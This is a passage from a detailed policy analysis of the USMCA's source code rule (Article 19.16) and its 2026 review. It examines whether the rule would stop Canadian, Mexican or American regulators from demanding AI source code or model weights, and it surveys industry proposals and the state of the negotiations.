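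The companies' best answer to Warren and Schakowsky is that the exception in Article 19.16 already lets regulators and courts see code when they have a specific reason to. By this argument, the rule only spares companies from handing over their most valuable property before anyone has a question about it. Neither CCIA nor BSA cited this exception. CCIA said more generally that the rules contain "significant flexibility" and that there was no credible evidence that they would constrain reasonable changes in American law.

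BSA relied on a different exception, which lets each government take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security. When critics argued that the pact conflicted with American restrictions on selling bulk personal data to China and other adversaries, BSA replied that each government judges for itself when the exception applies. On that reading, the United States could demand the weights of a model that might help someone build a weapon, regardless of what a new annex said about marketing. Canada and Mexico could demand weights from American developers on the same grounds. The exception would do little to help an agency find out why a hiring program rejects parents who have taken time off.

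The Indian case makes the appeal to exceptions less convincing. In practice, India's remaining demand is that companies hand over code after an attack, and the exception in Article 19.16 would probably allow this if the government protected the code from leaks. TIA still objected and asked India to remove "all language requiring source code disclosure." TIA would have fewer grounds for complaint if India defined what counts as an attack, but its request went well beyond a definition.

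Finally, the associations argue that common rules help small companies. CTA says that 80 percent of its more than 1,200 members are startups or small businesses, and TechNet argues that a single digital market across North America supports small and medium-sized enterprises in all three countries. Unlike a large company, a small one may be unable to afford lawyers who know each country's rules. It may decide not to sell abroad, especially if its code is its only valuable asset and a foreign agency wants a copy.

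But TechNet and CTA also want to stop governments from using revenue or user numbers to single out American companies. Legislators use such thresholds partly to spare small firms. Public Citizen objects that without them governments would have to regulate everyone identically or, more likely, give up on regulating the largest platforms. TechNet's proposal covers only thresholds "designed to capture" American companies, so it might allow other thresholds. Still, most of the largest online companies are American, so it would be hard to show that a threshold was meant to target size alone.

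### ITIF's proposals of July 2026

ITIF returned to the subject in July 2026 with *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago*, published after the United States had declined to extend the pact. ITIF regretted the decision because yearly reviews create uncertainty and delay investment, but it thought the governments should use the reviews to modernize the digital trade chapter.

As in November, ITIF wanted to turn the chapter into a "digital economy and security chapter" that would cover AI, quantum research and the alignment of export controls. It also wanted an explicit ban on digital services taxes and similar charges, such as Canada's levy on streaming. It listed protection for source code and algorithms among the chapter's most important commitments but did not propose extending it to model weights. It did not mention Warren or her letter.

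The chapter now exempts government purchasing, and ITIF's proposal to narrow that exemption could make it harder for officials to see source code. In November ITIF complained that the exemption "weakens protections for source code." In July it proposed keeping the exemption only where a government shows that it must store data at home to protect classified or similarly sensitive information, and only if the other two countries do not object.

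ITIF's examples in July all concerned where governments keep their data, and it may not have meant to restrict what a buyer can ask to see. But if the governments adopted the proposal as written, the exemption would no longer cover demands for code. A state agency choosing software to detect benefit fraud might then have to justify such a demand under Article 19.16, as a regulator does now.

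## What the three governments want

As of early December 2026, none of the three governments appeared to have publicly proposed adding a clause on model weights or deleting Article 19.16. But US policy on source code has changed more than once since 2016, so the lack of a US proposal so far is weak evidence of what the United States might ask for later.

### From mass-market software to all software

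The Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2016 had a source code rule. Two years later, American negotiators put its central sentence into the USMCA, with several changes.

| | Trans-Pacific Partnership, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Source code | Source code, and any algorithm expressed in it |
| Which software | Mass-market software, except software used for critical infrastructure | Any software owned by someone from another member country |
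| Regulators and courts | May require changes to code so that it complies with the law; patent proceedings are unaffected | May obtain code or algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding |
| Private contracts | May include terms on handing over code | Not mentioned |

The change in the second row is easy to overlook. If a Canadian developer wrote the hiring program for a single American employer, the USMCA rule would protect the code. The Pacific rule probably would not have, because the developer never offered the program to a mass market.

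Article 19.16 also adds algorithms. Under the older wording, a government could have argued that it wanted only the procedure the hiring program follows, not the text of the program. The addition makes that argument much harder.

The USMCA is better for regulators in one respect, though. Its negotiators protected more software than the Pacific rule did, and in return spelled out when officials could see the code. The Pacific rule had no general exception for investigations, so an agency that wanted the code of a mass-market product would have had to argue that it was not setting a condition of sale, or rely on exceptions elsewhere in the agreement.

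All three governments would still have source code obligations if they deleted Article 19.16. After President Trump withdrew from the Pacific agreement, Canada and Mexico went ahead with most of the other signatories and kept its source code article, so they would still owe each other that narrower promise. The United States would still owe Japan the wider one, because it made nearly the same promise as Article 19.16 in a digital trade agreement with Japan that took effect in January 2020 without a vote in Congress. Warren and Schakowsky's request would therefore free American regulators to demand code from Canadian and Mexican companies but not from Japanese ones.

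### The reversal of October 2023

The first Trump administration also proposed a source code rule to a large group of World Trade Organization members negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce. The Biden administration withdrew American support for that proposal in October 2023, and for others on data flows, data storage and discrimination against digital products. USTR said that many countries, including the United States, were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that it did not want trade rules to settle the matter in the meantime.

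The case for withdrawing was the critics' preemption argument, applied to a much larger group of countries. Nobody could yet know what kind of access a future American law would need.

Prominent Democrats opposed the decision. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, called it a win for China, which was taking part in the same talks. Business groups argued, as they would again in 2025, that the exceptions already left room to regulate and that foreign governments would now meet less resistance.

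Much of this disagreement is about whether the exceptions are broad enough to cover laws nobody has written yet. The administration's conduct was awkward for both sides. It wanted room for debate in Geneva but left in force Article 19.16, which had already removed some of that room. Yet if the exceptions were as broad as business groups believed, the administration had little reason to withdraw.

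In July 2024 the countries leading the World Trade Organization talks published a text with no rule on source code or the free flow of data, and the United States did not endorse it. American support might not have saved the source code rule, since some members had never wanted it, but the rule had little chance without its main sponsor. In May 2026, 67 members adopted an interim route toward an agreement on electronic commerce, according to the International Compliance Professionals Association (ICPA), a trade compliance group that tracks the review of the North American pact online.

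### What Washington has asked for since 2025

The second Trump administration has been much more willing to fight foreign digital rules, but in the North American review it has published little about source code. Based on official statements, ICPA expects it to defend the existing protection. That inference is reasonable because the first Trump administration negotiated the article.

Greer set out the administration's demands in closed briefings to the two congressional trade committees on 16 and 17 December 2025, and USTR published his opening statement. He said the pact "has been successful to a certain degree" but had not done enough for American manufacturing, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The accounting firm EY (2025) reported that most of the groups USTR had heard from supported the pact and wanted improvements. Greer divided the problems into those for Canada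 to fix, those for Mexico, and those for all three countries, and said his support for an extension depended on settling them.

On digital trade, Global News quoted a complaint about "the impact of Canada's Online Streaming Act and Online News Act" on American companies. The complaint was listed with dairy quotas, provincial bans on American alcohol and customs paperwork. CCIA had asked for action on the same two laws six weeks earlier, so the administration and the industry wanted the same thing on this point. The complaint does not directly concern what a regulator may inspect.

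Two later notices from USTR were no more specific about code. In September 2026 USTR asked for comments on foreign trade barriers, including restrictions on data flows, discrimination against digital products and "other restrictive technology requirements." A demand for source code would fit the last category, but USTR did not name it. In October it opened the consultation for the 2027 joint review with a notice that does not mention digital trade, although anyone may comment on any part of the pact. Comments are due on 12 January 2027, so CCIA has a chance to repeat or explain its request on weights, and the critics have a chance to answer.

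ICPA's tracker, updated on 18 October, still listed no published negotiating text and no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal for the digital trade chapter. In the entry on model weights, last checked in July, ICPA suggested that somebody might seek a side letter but did not attribute the idea to any government.

That absence is only weak evidence about the private talks. A Mexican official said in September that the list of American requests to Mexico had grown from 54 points to about 90, but that this was because existing requests had been split into more parts. Neither government seems to have published the list. A line about weights could already be on it, or be added late in the talks, without the public knowing.

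### Canada's position

On 1 June 2026, Canada formally recommended extending the pact for 16 years. It named digital trade and AI among the areas where the pact may need to adapt, but ICPA records no Canadian proposal on source code or model weights.

The Canadian government has been clearer about its own data. In August 2025 its technology agency, Shared Services Canada, asked companies for information about a "sovereign cloud." Government data would stay in Canada, and the provider could not be subject to foreign laws that might force it to hand over the data without Canada's consent. Canada would violate Article 19.12 if it imposed such a requirement on private business, but the chapter's exemption for government purchasing probably covers the sovereign cloud. ITIF wants to shrink that exemption, so Ottawa could resist its proposal for reasons unrelated to AI.

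While the review was under way, Canada's innovation department also held a public consultation on AI transparency, from 23 July to 23 September 2026. The minister Evan Solomon led it. Its five themes included how to detect and identify AI-generated content, track serious incidents involving AI, and track what AI agents do and how they interact. An agent is a system that can take a series of actions by itself, such as booking travel or changing files. The department has promised a summary of the responses but has not given a date for it, and it has not yet proposed a law.

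ICPA thinks that rules on AI transparency could conflict with Article 19.16, but most of the ideas in the consultation need not. A company can label an artificial video without revealing how its model works, and it can report that its chatbot gave someone dangerous advice without giving officials the program. Even tracking agents may require only a record of their actions. A conflict would be more likely if Canada required officials to read an agent's code before a company could offer it to the public. CCIA's clause would matter if Canada also demanded the model's weights before release.

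Canada has already given up some digital policies under American pressure. It repealed its digital services tax and announced that it would reduce what foreign streaming services must contribute to Canadian programs. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney told Parliament that he would not reverse either decision, even though the trade talks they were meant to help had failed. He has been less flexible about protecting the French language and Canadian culture.

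### Mexico's position

Mexico supports a common digital market but defends the powers it kept under an annex to the chapter. The annex protects some of Mexico's telecommunications and constitutional rules. Mexico has not published a comprehensive proposal for the chapter, so its recent laws and decrees give a better idea of the powers it wants to use.

In October 2026 President Claudia Sheinbaum issued a decree to protect children on digital platforms, including social networks, video games and app stores. Platforms must check users' ages by some means other than asking them, carry out periodic risk assessments, and keep evidence for at least 90 working days when they remove content or an account. They had 30 days to report what they had done. The decree has no penalties, though Sheinbaum said a law with penalties would follow if platforms ignored it.

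Mexico has also given its tax authorities access to company data. In CSIS's *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, Diego Marroquín Bitar describes a tax provision, due to take effect in April 2026, that requires platforms to provide permanent, real-time access to information about income and users. He says the law limits this access to tax purposes, but objects that it sets up no independent oversight and no clear limits on using the data for other purposes.

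The tax authorities' demand for records of sales and users is intrusive, and a foreign company has reason to dislike it. But those records include neither source code nor weights, so a company could comply fully and still keep its model secret. The children's decree likewise requires platforms to take certain steps and report on them. A treaty clause on weights would not affect either measure, which may be one reason weights have attracted so little attention in the talks with Mexico.

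Electronic payments have attracted more attention. Greer and the Mexican economy secretary, Marcelo Ebrard, confirmed in July that they were a topic of the talks. In October Mexico's lower house passed a bill on digital payments by 330 votes to 122, and Senate committees approved it eight days later. How such a law treats American payment companies could affect the negotiations, but that issue concerns market access more than access to code.

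### The talks in 2026

The United States and Mexico began technical discussions in March. According to AS/COA's *Tracking the U.S.-Mexico Talks in the USMCA Review*, the first formal round covered steel, aluminum, economic security and how much of a car must come from North America for it to qualify for preferential treatment. The second round added agriculture.

On 1 July the three governments met by video for the joint review. Canada and Mexico were willing to extend the pact. The United States declined to renew it "in its current form" and promised to keep working on "the Agreement's shortcomings and our trade deficits," according to a USTR statement reprinted by the radio station WTAQ (*Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). The statement did not specify the shortcomings.

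The third round with Mexico began on 22 July, the date of Warren and Schakowsky's letter. The Canadian Press' *Trump's trade czar says he hopes to give Canada CUSMA 'options'* (2026) reports that Greer said the same day that he hoped to give Trump, Canada and Mexico "options" for renewing the pact by the end of the year. The negotiators discussed cars, metals, labor, agriculture, economic security and electronic payments. They remained far apart on how much American content vehicles must contain, according to Forbes México's *Cuarta ronda de negociaciones entre México y EU para septiembre* (2026). A fourth round was planned for September but slipped to October. In mid-October, Ebrard said only that he expected it before the end of the year, and he denied that the talks had stalled.

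The Canadian talks went worse, collapsing in August when Canada walked away after what Global News' *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says* called "last-minute terms." Carney said the proposed terms were unfair and that Canada would not compromise on its language and culture. Reports at the time partly blamed American objections to "discoverability" rules, which would require streaming services to make Canadian programs easier to find. Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disputed this, and Greer later said Canada had abandoned a nearly finished deal.

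If those reports were right, a digital rule helped to end the talks, though not the kind of rule that worries Warren. A discoverability requirement affects what a recommendation algorithm shows a viewer in Quebec. A government can check compliance by looking at what appears on screen, and may not need the code.

In August the United States put 50 percent tariffs on a range of Canadian goods, and on 8 September Canada answered with tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods. Later that month the United States banned imports of some Canadian alcohol, dairy products and vehicles. Trump said in early October that he was in "no rush" to resume talks. But by November Lutnick was pushing to revive them, even though his own late demands had led to the breakdown, according to *Trump official who derailed trade talks is now reviving them* (Kapelos and Ha, 2026).

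By the end of November Greer thought the two sides were "fairly close," with cars, steel, aluminum and lumber as the main obstacles (Percival, 2026, *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal*). Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary agreement at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They wanted a deal before 1 January, when Trump had threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50 percent. Steve Verheul, who negotiated the USMCA for Canada, warned against making concessions before the wider talks on the pact (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). Neither article mentions a proposal on source code, model weights or AI.

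El Financiero's *Sheinbaum y Trump firmarían acuerdo provisional en cumbre del T-MEC* (2026) reported that Mexico was also working toward an interim deal that the two presidents might sign in Miami. On 4 December Sheinbaum said the deal concerned tariffs on cars, steel and aluminum and would not replace the review of the pact (Mejía, 2026, *Acuerdo que se firmará con EU en el G-20 es sobre aranceles*).

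Deals of this sort would leave Article 19.16 as it is. They could still contain separate digital commitments, as some of the administration's agreements with other countries do, so the critics have reason to read the texts when they appear. Canada and Mexico have been bargaining mainly for relief from tariffs that are already hurting their factories. If Washington asked for a clause on model weights in return, either government might consider it a small concession, especially since few companies that own valuable models are Canadian or Mexican.

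### A side letter on AI

In the CSIS paper *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, Marroquín Bitar argued that the governments should use the review to rule out any change to the digital trade chapter and instead attach a separate letter on AI to the pact. They would agree on common definitions of AI risks, recognize one another's safety standards and coordinate investment in data centers. A permanent working group would keep the arrangement up to date.

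His main reason for leaving the chapter closed is that the existing rules work and companies have built on them. He puts digital trade across North America's borders at more than $250 billion a year. If negotiators reopen one article, companies cannot be sure what will happen to the others, and some may delay investments. A letter outside the chapter could deal with newer technology without that risk. He also wanted the governments to settle the matter early because he expected cars, steel and energy to crowd out digital trade, as they largely did.

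Marroquín Bitar addresses his more original argument to Washington. When a Mexican uses an American search engine, the company receives valuable data and charges nothing, so the trade statistics record no sale. He cites an estimate by the economist Dan Ciuriak that counting the data would add $800 billion to $900 billion a year to American exports. The United States would therefore have more to lose from weaker digital rules than its trade deficits suggest. Marroquín Bitar concedes that the figure is debatable. It also covers American exports to the whole world, while the chapter governs trade with only two countries.

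The estimate also supports letting data cross borders, but it does little to justify keeping source code secret. CSIS lists source code secrecy among the rules to preserve but doesn't defend it separately. A government could keep its promises on data and drop the one on code, and the search engine would still collect the same information. Warren and Schakowsky could accept most of the economic case for the chapter and still want Article 19.16 removed.

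CSIS's letter is less restrictive than CCIA's annex because it does not propose a clause on weights. It also does not propose to clarify when regulators may see code, so it would not resolve the present dispute. The recognition of safety standards is the part most likely to affect regulators. If the United States had to accept a Canadian safety certificate for a chatbot, companies would not have to pay for the same test twice. But a state that wanted a stricter test might be told that a treaty had already settled the question, even if the test required no code.

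## What the source code rule forbids when the software is an AI system

None of the three governments has proposed to clarify Article 19.16, so a dispute about AI would depend on the wording negotiated in 2018. As of October 2026, ICPA had found no completed panel report on any part of the digital trade chapter. A panel would read the article under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which gives words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Either side could cite that purpose, because the chapter exists to remove barriers to digital trade, but the pact's preamble also recognizes each government's right to regulate in the public interest, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020).

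### What the ban covers

The ban limits what a government may "require," so developers can still show their code voluntarily. It applies to "the transfer of, or access to," source code. A company transfers code when it hands over a copy, and gives access when it lets an official read the code on a computer in the company's own office. The ban would therefore still apply if a government required access only in a secure reading room, although this would reduce the risk of leaks.

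The pact does not define source code, so the legal scholar Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits*, starts from the dictionary meaning. In that sense, source code is a program in a source language, which must be converted into another form before a computer can run it. Irion concludes that this includes code generated by another program. A developer would therefore not lose protection by letting an AI system write its software.

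Irion also argues that the ban covers application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs send a system questions and receive its answers, because programmers write those in source code too. If so, a government could not make a developer open an interface for outside testing. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) share the worry in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* and want future treaties to exclude interfaces expressly. But this reading seems to go too far. Someone who sends a question through an interface sees the answer but not the code behind it, just as chatbot users do. A law that made developers reveal the code of the interface itself would come closer to what the ban forbids.

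The pact also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code," so an official probably could not make the hiring program's developer write out its scoring procedure in plain English before the program went on sale. A law might instead require the developer to say which facts about applicants the program uses and whether anyone has tested it for bias against parents. Those answers would not be "a defined sequence of steps," so the ban should not cover them.

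Some later agreements are clearer about descriptions. A footnote in the agreement between Britain and Ukraine excludes from protection an algorithm's expression "in any other form, including in prose." Kushe (2026), in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, reports a similar footnote in the agreement between India and Britain, and thinks it leaves room for technical documents such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and performance. The USMCA has no such footnote, so a company could object to a demand for a very exact description.

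The ban applies only to demands a government makes "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of software, or of a product containing it, such as a car or a heart monitor. The European Union's agreements with Japan and Britain, as Irion quotes them, also bar governments from requiring access to code, but they do not include this limit.

If a developer must submit its code to get a license to sell, submitting the code is plainly a condition of sale. A law that lets anyone sell a model but fines developers who later refuse to show their code is harder to classify. A developer that refuses can keep selling, so the demand is not literally a condition. The developer's government would argue that a large fine, repeated every year, has the same effect, and that "use" covers the whole time customers run the software. The article does not specify how much pressure turns a duty into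 a condition.

### When a regulator may see the code

Paragraph 2 still lets a regulator or court require a company to "preserve and make available" its code or algorithms for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding." Inspections and examinations, which descriptions of the exception often omit, can be routine. Bank examiners visit healthy banks on a schedule, and health inspectors inspect restaurants where nobody has fallen ill.

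The pact only "permits" these demands, as Global Affairs Canada puts it. The power to make them has to come from domestic law, so an agency whose legislature never authorized it to demand source code gets no such power from Article 19.16. Canada did not amend any law to comply with the digital trade chapter. This suggests that Ottawa saw no conflict with the powers its regulators had in 2020, but it is little evidence of whether the chapter would conflict with powers they might want over AI.

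Several scholars and campaigners think the exception is too narrow for AI. Irion reads it as allowing only case-by-case demands after a product is on the market. Jones and colleagues repeat the criticism that it leaves no room for advance oversight like that in the European Union's AI Act. The Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a coalition of American and European consumer groups, also calls the USMCA's exemptions narrow. These opinions are not entirely independent. Irion was one of Jones's seven co-authors on the brief, and received a $5,000 subgrant for the earlier article from an alliance that Public Citizen manages.

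Their reading makes "inspection" and "examination" nearly redundant. If officials could ask for code only after something had gone wrong, "investigation" and "enforcement action" would have covered nearly every case.

The critics' best evidence is the word "specific." The agreement between Britain and Ukraine lists the same five kinds of proceeding without that word, and it adds "designated conformity assessment" bodies, which check whether products meet a standard. Jones and colleagues accept that newer texts like this one allow some checks before sale. If they are right, the missing word, the added bodies or both must make those checks possible. The agreement between India and the European Union also uses the looser wording and covers the same kinds of proceeding, but Kushe still expects Indian regulators to get access only once a case is under way.

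But an inspection can be both specific and routine. It is specific if the agency names a company, a model, a date and its reason for wanting the code, even if it plans to inspect a competitor next month. A standing rule that every developer must submit its code is not specific in any ordinary sense.

The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026) allows and forbids roughly the same demands. It copies most of Article 19.16, including the word "specific." According to the commentary, the clause gives regulators the tools for "targeted oversight" but rules out general demands for disclosure in advance. The organization is an intergovernmental body whose members include Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Pakistan. None of the USMCA countries belongs to it, so a USMCA panel would not have to give the commentary any weight. Still, the organization is more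 confident than the academic critics that regulators can work with this wording.

The model agreement also sets conditions that the USMCA lacks. An official must show that access is necessary, give written notice, consider less intrusive alternatives and normally decide within 90 days, and the company can appeal. The USMCA requires only safeguards against unauthorized disclosure, and a footnote preserves the disclosed code's status as a trade secret. So once a North American agency has a specific proceeding, the USMCA article puts few limits on what it may ask for.

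Paragraph 2 does much less for people outside government. It lets a regulator or a court demand code but names only "the regulatory body" as the recipient, which is probably a drafting slip, since judicial proceedings are on the list. The 17 Members of Congress who wrote to USTR in 2025 objected that the exception covers disclosure only to governments, while many proposed AI laws rely on outside auditors. A regulator could probably hire outside experts, because the safeguards concern only "unauthorized" disclosure. But Jones and colleagues point out that unions and consumer groups may want to assess a system before anyone uses it. If a law gave a union the right to read the hiring program's code before an employer could install it, the exception would not protect that law.

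### Whether the rule already covers model weights

If model weights count as source code, or as an algorithm expressed in source code, both the ban and the exception apply to them. Otherwise, the article doesn't restrict government demands for weights.

The argument for including trained models starts with the loose meaning of "code." Jones and colleagues, who consulted computer scientists, report that the field has no settled definition of source code and that "code" often refers to trained models, since a computer can execute them as instructions. They think the ban might even cover training data, but that is a stretch, because data such as old job applications does not instruct a computer to do anything.

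The companies have a stronger argument under the definition of an algorithm. Without its weights, the hiring program's procedure is to multiply each number by something and add up the results, which nobody could use to choose an applicant. The steps are fully defined only with the weights 0.5, 0.3 and minus 0.4. The companies could add that the negotiators wanted to stop governments from extracting commercial secrets, and that the weights are often a developer's most valuable secret. The Digital Cooperation Organization's commentary gives them some support, since it mentions "models" among the sensitive material that forced disclosure could spread.

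The pact protects an algorithm only if it is "expressed in that source code." Developers of large models generally store the weights in separate files, which the code loads when it runs, so someone could read all the code without learning any of the weights. People also don't write weights in a programming language.

Work on copyright makes a similar distinction. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats the software that trains and runs a model as an ordinary computer program but calls the legal status of the weights an open question. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) distinguishes weights even from object code, the machine-readable version of a program, because object code mostly derives from something a person wrote. Neither paper is about trade, and human authorship is a poor test here if Irion is right about machine-generated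 code. Still, both show that lawyers can treat a model's code and weights as different things, which is some evidence of ordinary meaning.

Weights stored in separate files probably fall outside Article 19.16. On that reading, the article would protect the hiring program's three weights as part of the source code if the programmers had typed them into the program's instructions, but not if they had moved the same numbers to another file. The program would work exactly the same either way, so a panel might hesitate to make protection depend on where the numbers are stored.

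If negotiators expressly extended the rule to weights, they would resolve the doubt in the companies' favor. If they added weights to both paragraphs, an agency could still obtain them for a specific inspection or investigation, but a government could no longer require developers to hand them over before release. If they added weights only to the ban, as CCIA's request would, even access for an inspection or investigation would be in doubt.

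The negotiators would also have to decide what "access" to weights means. Auditors sometimes calculate gradients, which show how a small change to a model's inputs or weights would alter its answers. Their software has to use the weights to do this, so a ban on access might stop them even if they never saw or copied the weights.

Adding weights to the USMCA clause could also affect other treaties. The United States or Japan could then argue that the nearly identical clause in their own trade agreement does not cover weights.

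### Exceptions elsewhere in the pact

A government that breaks Article 19.16 and cannot rely on paragraph 2 may still defend itself under the pact's general exceptions in Article 32.1, which borrow from the World Trade Organization's agreement on services. The accepted grounds include protecting public morals and human life or health. The government has to prove that its measure is necessary. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, argues in *Digital trade* that the usual test, whether a less trade-restrictive measure would do, is nearly impossible to pass. The House Democrats' count of two successes in 48 attempts at the World Trade Organization supports this view, but those 48 are disputes that another government thought worth bringing, so they are not a fair sample of all laws.

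The trade lawyers Mitchell, Let and Tang, whom Jones and colleagues quote, see a limited use for these exceptions. They advise regulators to demand code only in exceptional cases where an AI system poses a high risk to one of the protected interests, and to specify the level of protection they want. Irion likewise thinks a law aimed at high-risk systems has a better chance than a broad one. A government could probably defend a check on software that controls an insulin pump more easily than the same check on a hiring program.

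The three governments agreed in an annex, which the International Trade Administration publishes with the chapter, that measures necessary to protect children from sexual exploitation are also necessary to protect public morals. A government that wanted to inspect an image generator's code for this reason could cite that agreement, but it would still have to show that it needed the code and could not simply test the images the system produced.

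The security exception, which BSA cited in its comments, is easier to use because each government decides for itself when it applies, but it would not cover most harms to consumers or workers.

The chapter does not apply to government procurement, so no exception is needed there, but Jones and colleagues identify two gaps. First, when a government pays a private company to run a public service, the exclusion may not cover the software that company uses. Second, a company that sells software to the government may have built it on another developer's model, which the seller cannot access.

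The chapter also does not apply to information that a government holds or to measures for collecting it. Read literally, this would exempt every government demand for source code, because the government would hold whatever it collected. A panel would be unlikely to accept that reading, because it would leave Article 19.16 with almost nothing to forbid.

### Five laws a government might pass

The article protects only software owned by someone from another member country, so each law below is a hypothetical Canadian law applied to models owned by American companies.

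Article 19.16 forbids Canada from requiring developers to deposit a model's source code with an agency before they can sell the model. Canada might argue that the agency was conducting an "examination," but a deposit rule applies to every developer, whether or not an official ever opens the files. If that counted as a specific examination, the ban would mean very little. Canada would have to rely on the security exception or the general exceptions. The European Union faced a similar problem when drafting its AI Act and, according to Jones and colleagues, scaled back its plans to stay consistent with its own trade commitments on source code. Canada would have a much stronger case if its law let an agency pause one release and read that model's code because early tests had alarmed it.

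**Weights deposited before sale.** The text doesn't settle whether Canada could require this, but Canada would have the better argument. It could argue that weights are neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in source code, so it would not need an exception. If a panel disagreed, this law would fail for the same reasons as the source code law. CCIA's clause would forbid the requirement outright.

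The article allows a regulator to demand source code after an incident. Suppose a chatbot gives several people dangerous medical advice and a regulator investigates. The regulator can order the developer to hand over the code if Canadian law gives it that power and it protects the code from leaks. It could ask for the weights too, because if the ban covers them, the exception in paragraph 2 presumably does as well. Irion cites the American investigation into Volkswagen's emissions cheating, in which academics reviewed the software and found the section responsible.

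With AI, it may be hard to find out which version of the model gave the advice. Paragraph 2 lets a regulator order a company to "preserve" its code, but by then the developer may have retrained the model. Kushe suggests that treaties define a fixed version for auditors to examine and require companies to keep records of users' questions and the system's replies. Canada could require such records without a new treaty, because Article 19.16 does not protect them.

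**A yearly examination of every large model.** This is the hardest of the five, and the text leaves it open. Irion would probably consider it forbidden, since the examiners would not be responding to a particular case. But the article lists examinations and does not limit them to products that have already caused harm. Much would depend on how Canada wrote the law. The examination would be more likely to be allowed if the agency sent each developer a separate order that named the model and explained why the examiners needed its code, and if a developer that refused had to pay a fine but could keep its product on the market. A law that required every developer to upload its code each January or stop selling would look much more like a deposit rule.

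Canada would take a greater risk if it left the work to private auditors. Article 1.4 of the pact requires a government to ensure that anyone exercising authority it has delegated also follows the pact, so Canada could not avoid the ban by having an accounting firm demand the code. It could argue that a firm acting on a regulator's orders was part of the regulator's examination. That argument would not work for auditors whom the developers chose and paid, so the ban would still be an obstacle unless those auditors could do the job without seeing the code.

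The article allows Canada to require **published safety plans and incident reports** as a condition of sale, because the ban applies only to source code and algorithms. A developer can explain how it tests for dangerous abilities, who may stop a release and what went wrong last month without revealing either. The one risk is a law that requires too much detail. If a safety plan had to set out every step by which the hiring program scored an applicant, the company could object that Canada was in effect demanding its algorithm.

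## Whether the pact limits American regulators

An American law that demanded code from American developers would not break Article 19.16, although a Canadian law that demanded the same code could. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* limits the article's protection to software "owned by a person of another Party." The article therefore protects American software in Canada and Mexico, and Canadian and Mexican software in the United States, but OpenAI cannot rely on it against California. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek cannot rely on it either, because China is not a member.

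Warren and Schakowsky leave this condition out of their letter. The 17 Members of Congress who wrote to USTR in 2025 quoted the article but replaced the words about ownership with an ellipsis. Without those words, the article seems to protect every developer from every American regulator.

### One state law and two developers

Suppose a state wants to catch hiring programs that penalize applicants for time out of work. Its legislature bars the sale of any hiring program until the developer gives the source code to the state labor department. OpenAI and Cohere, an AI developer in Toronto, both want to sell hiring programs there.

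OpenAI must deposit its code or stay out of the market, and the pact gives it no grounds to object. Cohere faces the same choice, but it is a Canadian company, and Article 19.16 forbids the state from demanding its code as a condition of sale. The exception for specific inspections and examinations would probably not help the state, because the deposit rule applies to everyone.

The legislature could remove the conflict by exempting software that Canadians or Mexicans own. The digital trade chapter does not stop a government from treating its own companies worse than its neighbors' companies. American developers would complain, with some justification, that the state was favoring their foreign rivals. The state could instead drop the deposit and let inspectors order code from one named company at a time, whatever its nationality.

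Article 19.16 mentions only who owns the code, so it makes no difference where the programmers work. If Google's engineers write a program in Toronto and Google's American company owns it, the article does not protect the code from an American state. Article 19.4, the non-discrimination clause, is broader because it covers digital products created in another member country as well as those that its people or companies own.

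Trade agreements usually assign a company to the country under whose law it is organized, even if foreigners own all its shares. On that test, an American developer's Canadian subsidiary is Canadian, and Article 19.16 protects the subsidiary's code from American regulators. A developer might then try to shield its code at home by transferring ownership to a Canadian subsidiary. Some trade rules let governments deny benefits to a company that does no real business where it is registered, but the digital trade chapter has no such article.

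Still, the maneuver would be worth little, because the transfer could bring a large tax bill and Canada would have to take up a complaint against an American state for a company that is in substance American. The condition can also work against foreign developers. If Cohere assigned its code to a subsidiary organized in Delaware, the code would probably lose its protection in the United States.

CCIA's proposed promise on model weights has no condition on who owns the model. If negotiators adopted it without adding one, the United States would be promising Canada and Mexico not to demand weights even from American developers, a promise neither neighbor would have much reason to enforce.

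### The pact in American courts

When Congress approved the pact, it also limited the pact's force at home. Under section 102 of the implementing act (19 U.S.C. § 4512), no provision of the USMCA has effect if it is inconsistent with "any law of the United States," whether that law came before or after the act. If Congress required every developer to submit source code before releasing a model, a federal agency could enforce the requirement against Cohere as well as OpenAI. The act also preserves agencies' existing powers unless it specifically changes them.

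State laws are more open to challenge, but a court may declare one invalid for conflicting with the pact only if the United States brings the case. The same rule protects city and county laws and state regulation of insurance. A court could also strike down a single application of a law. For example, the Justice Department might win a ruling that a state cannot demand Cohere's code, and the state could still demand OpenAI's.

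Companies cannot use the pact in court, because section 102 gives only the United States a claim or defense under it. Cohere could not sue the state under the pact, and if the state fined Cohere for refusing to deposit its code, the company could not argue in its defense that the demand broke the pact.

The pact could still influence how a court reads an unclear law, because American courts generally try to interpret ambiguous statutes consistently with the country's international obligations. Under the pact, when a question about it arises in a domestic court and one of the three governments thinks it important enough to intervene, the Free Trade Commission tries to agree on an interpretation for the court. If it cannot agree, each government may submit its own view.

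Rethink Trade's phrase "international preemption" is misleading if a reader takes it literally. When a federal statute preempts a state law, a company can usually raise the conflict in its own defense, but a state law that conflicts with the USMCA stays in force until the federal government sues and wins.

That is less reassuring for the states than it might be, because the Trump administration is already challenging state AI laws and could add the pact to its arguments. But it would gain little, since winning on that ground would exempt only software with Canadian or Mexican owners.

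### What Canada or Mexico could do

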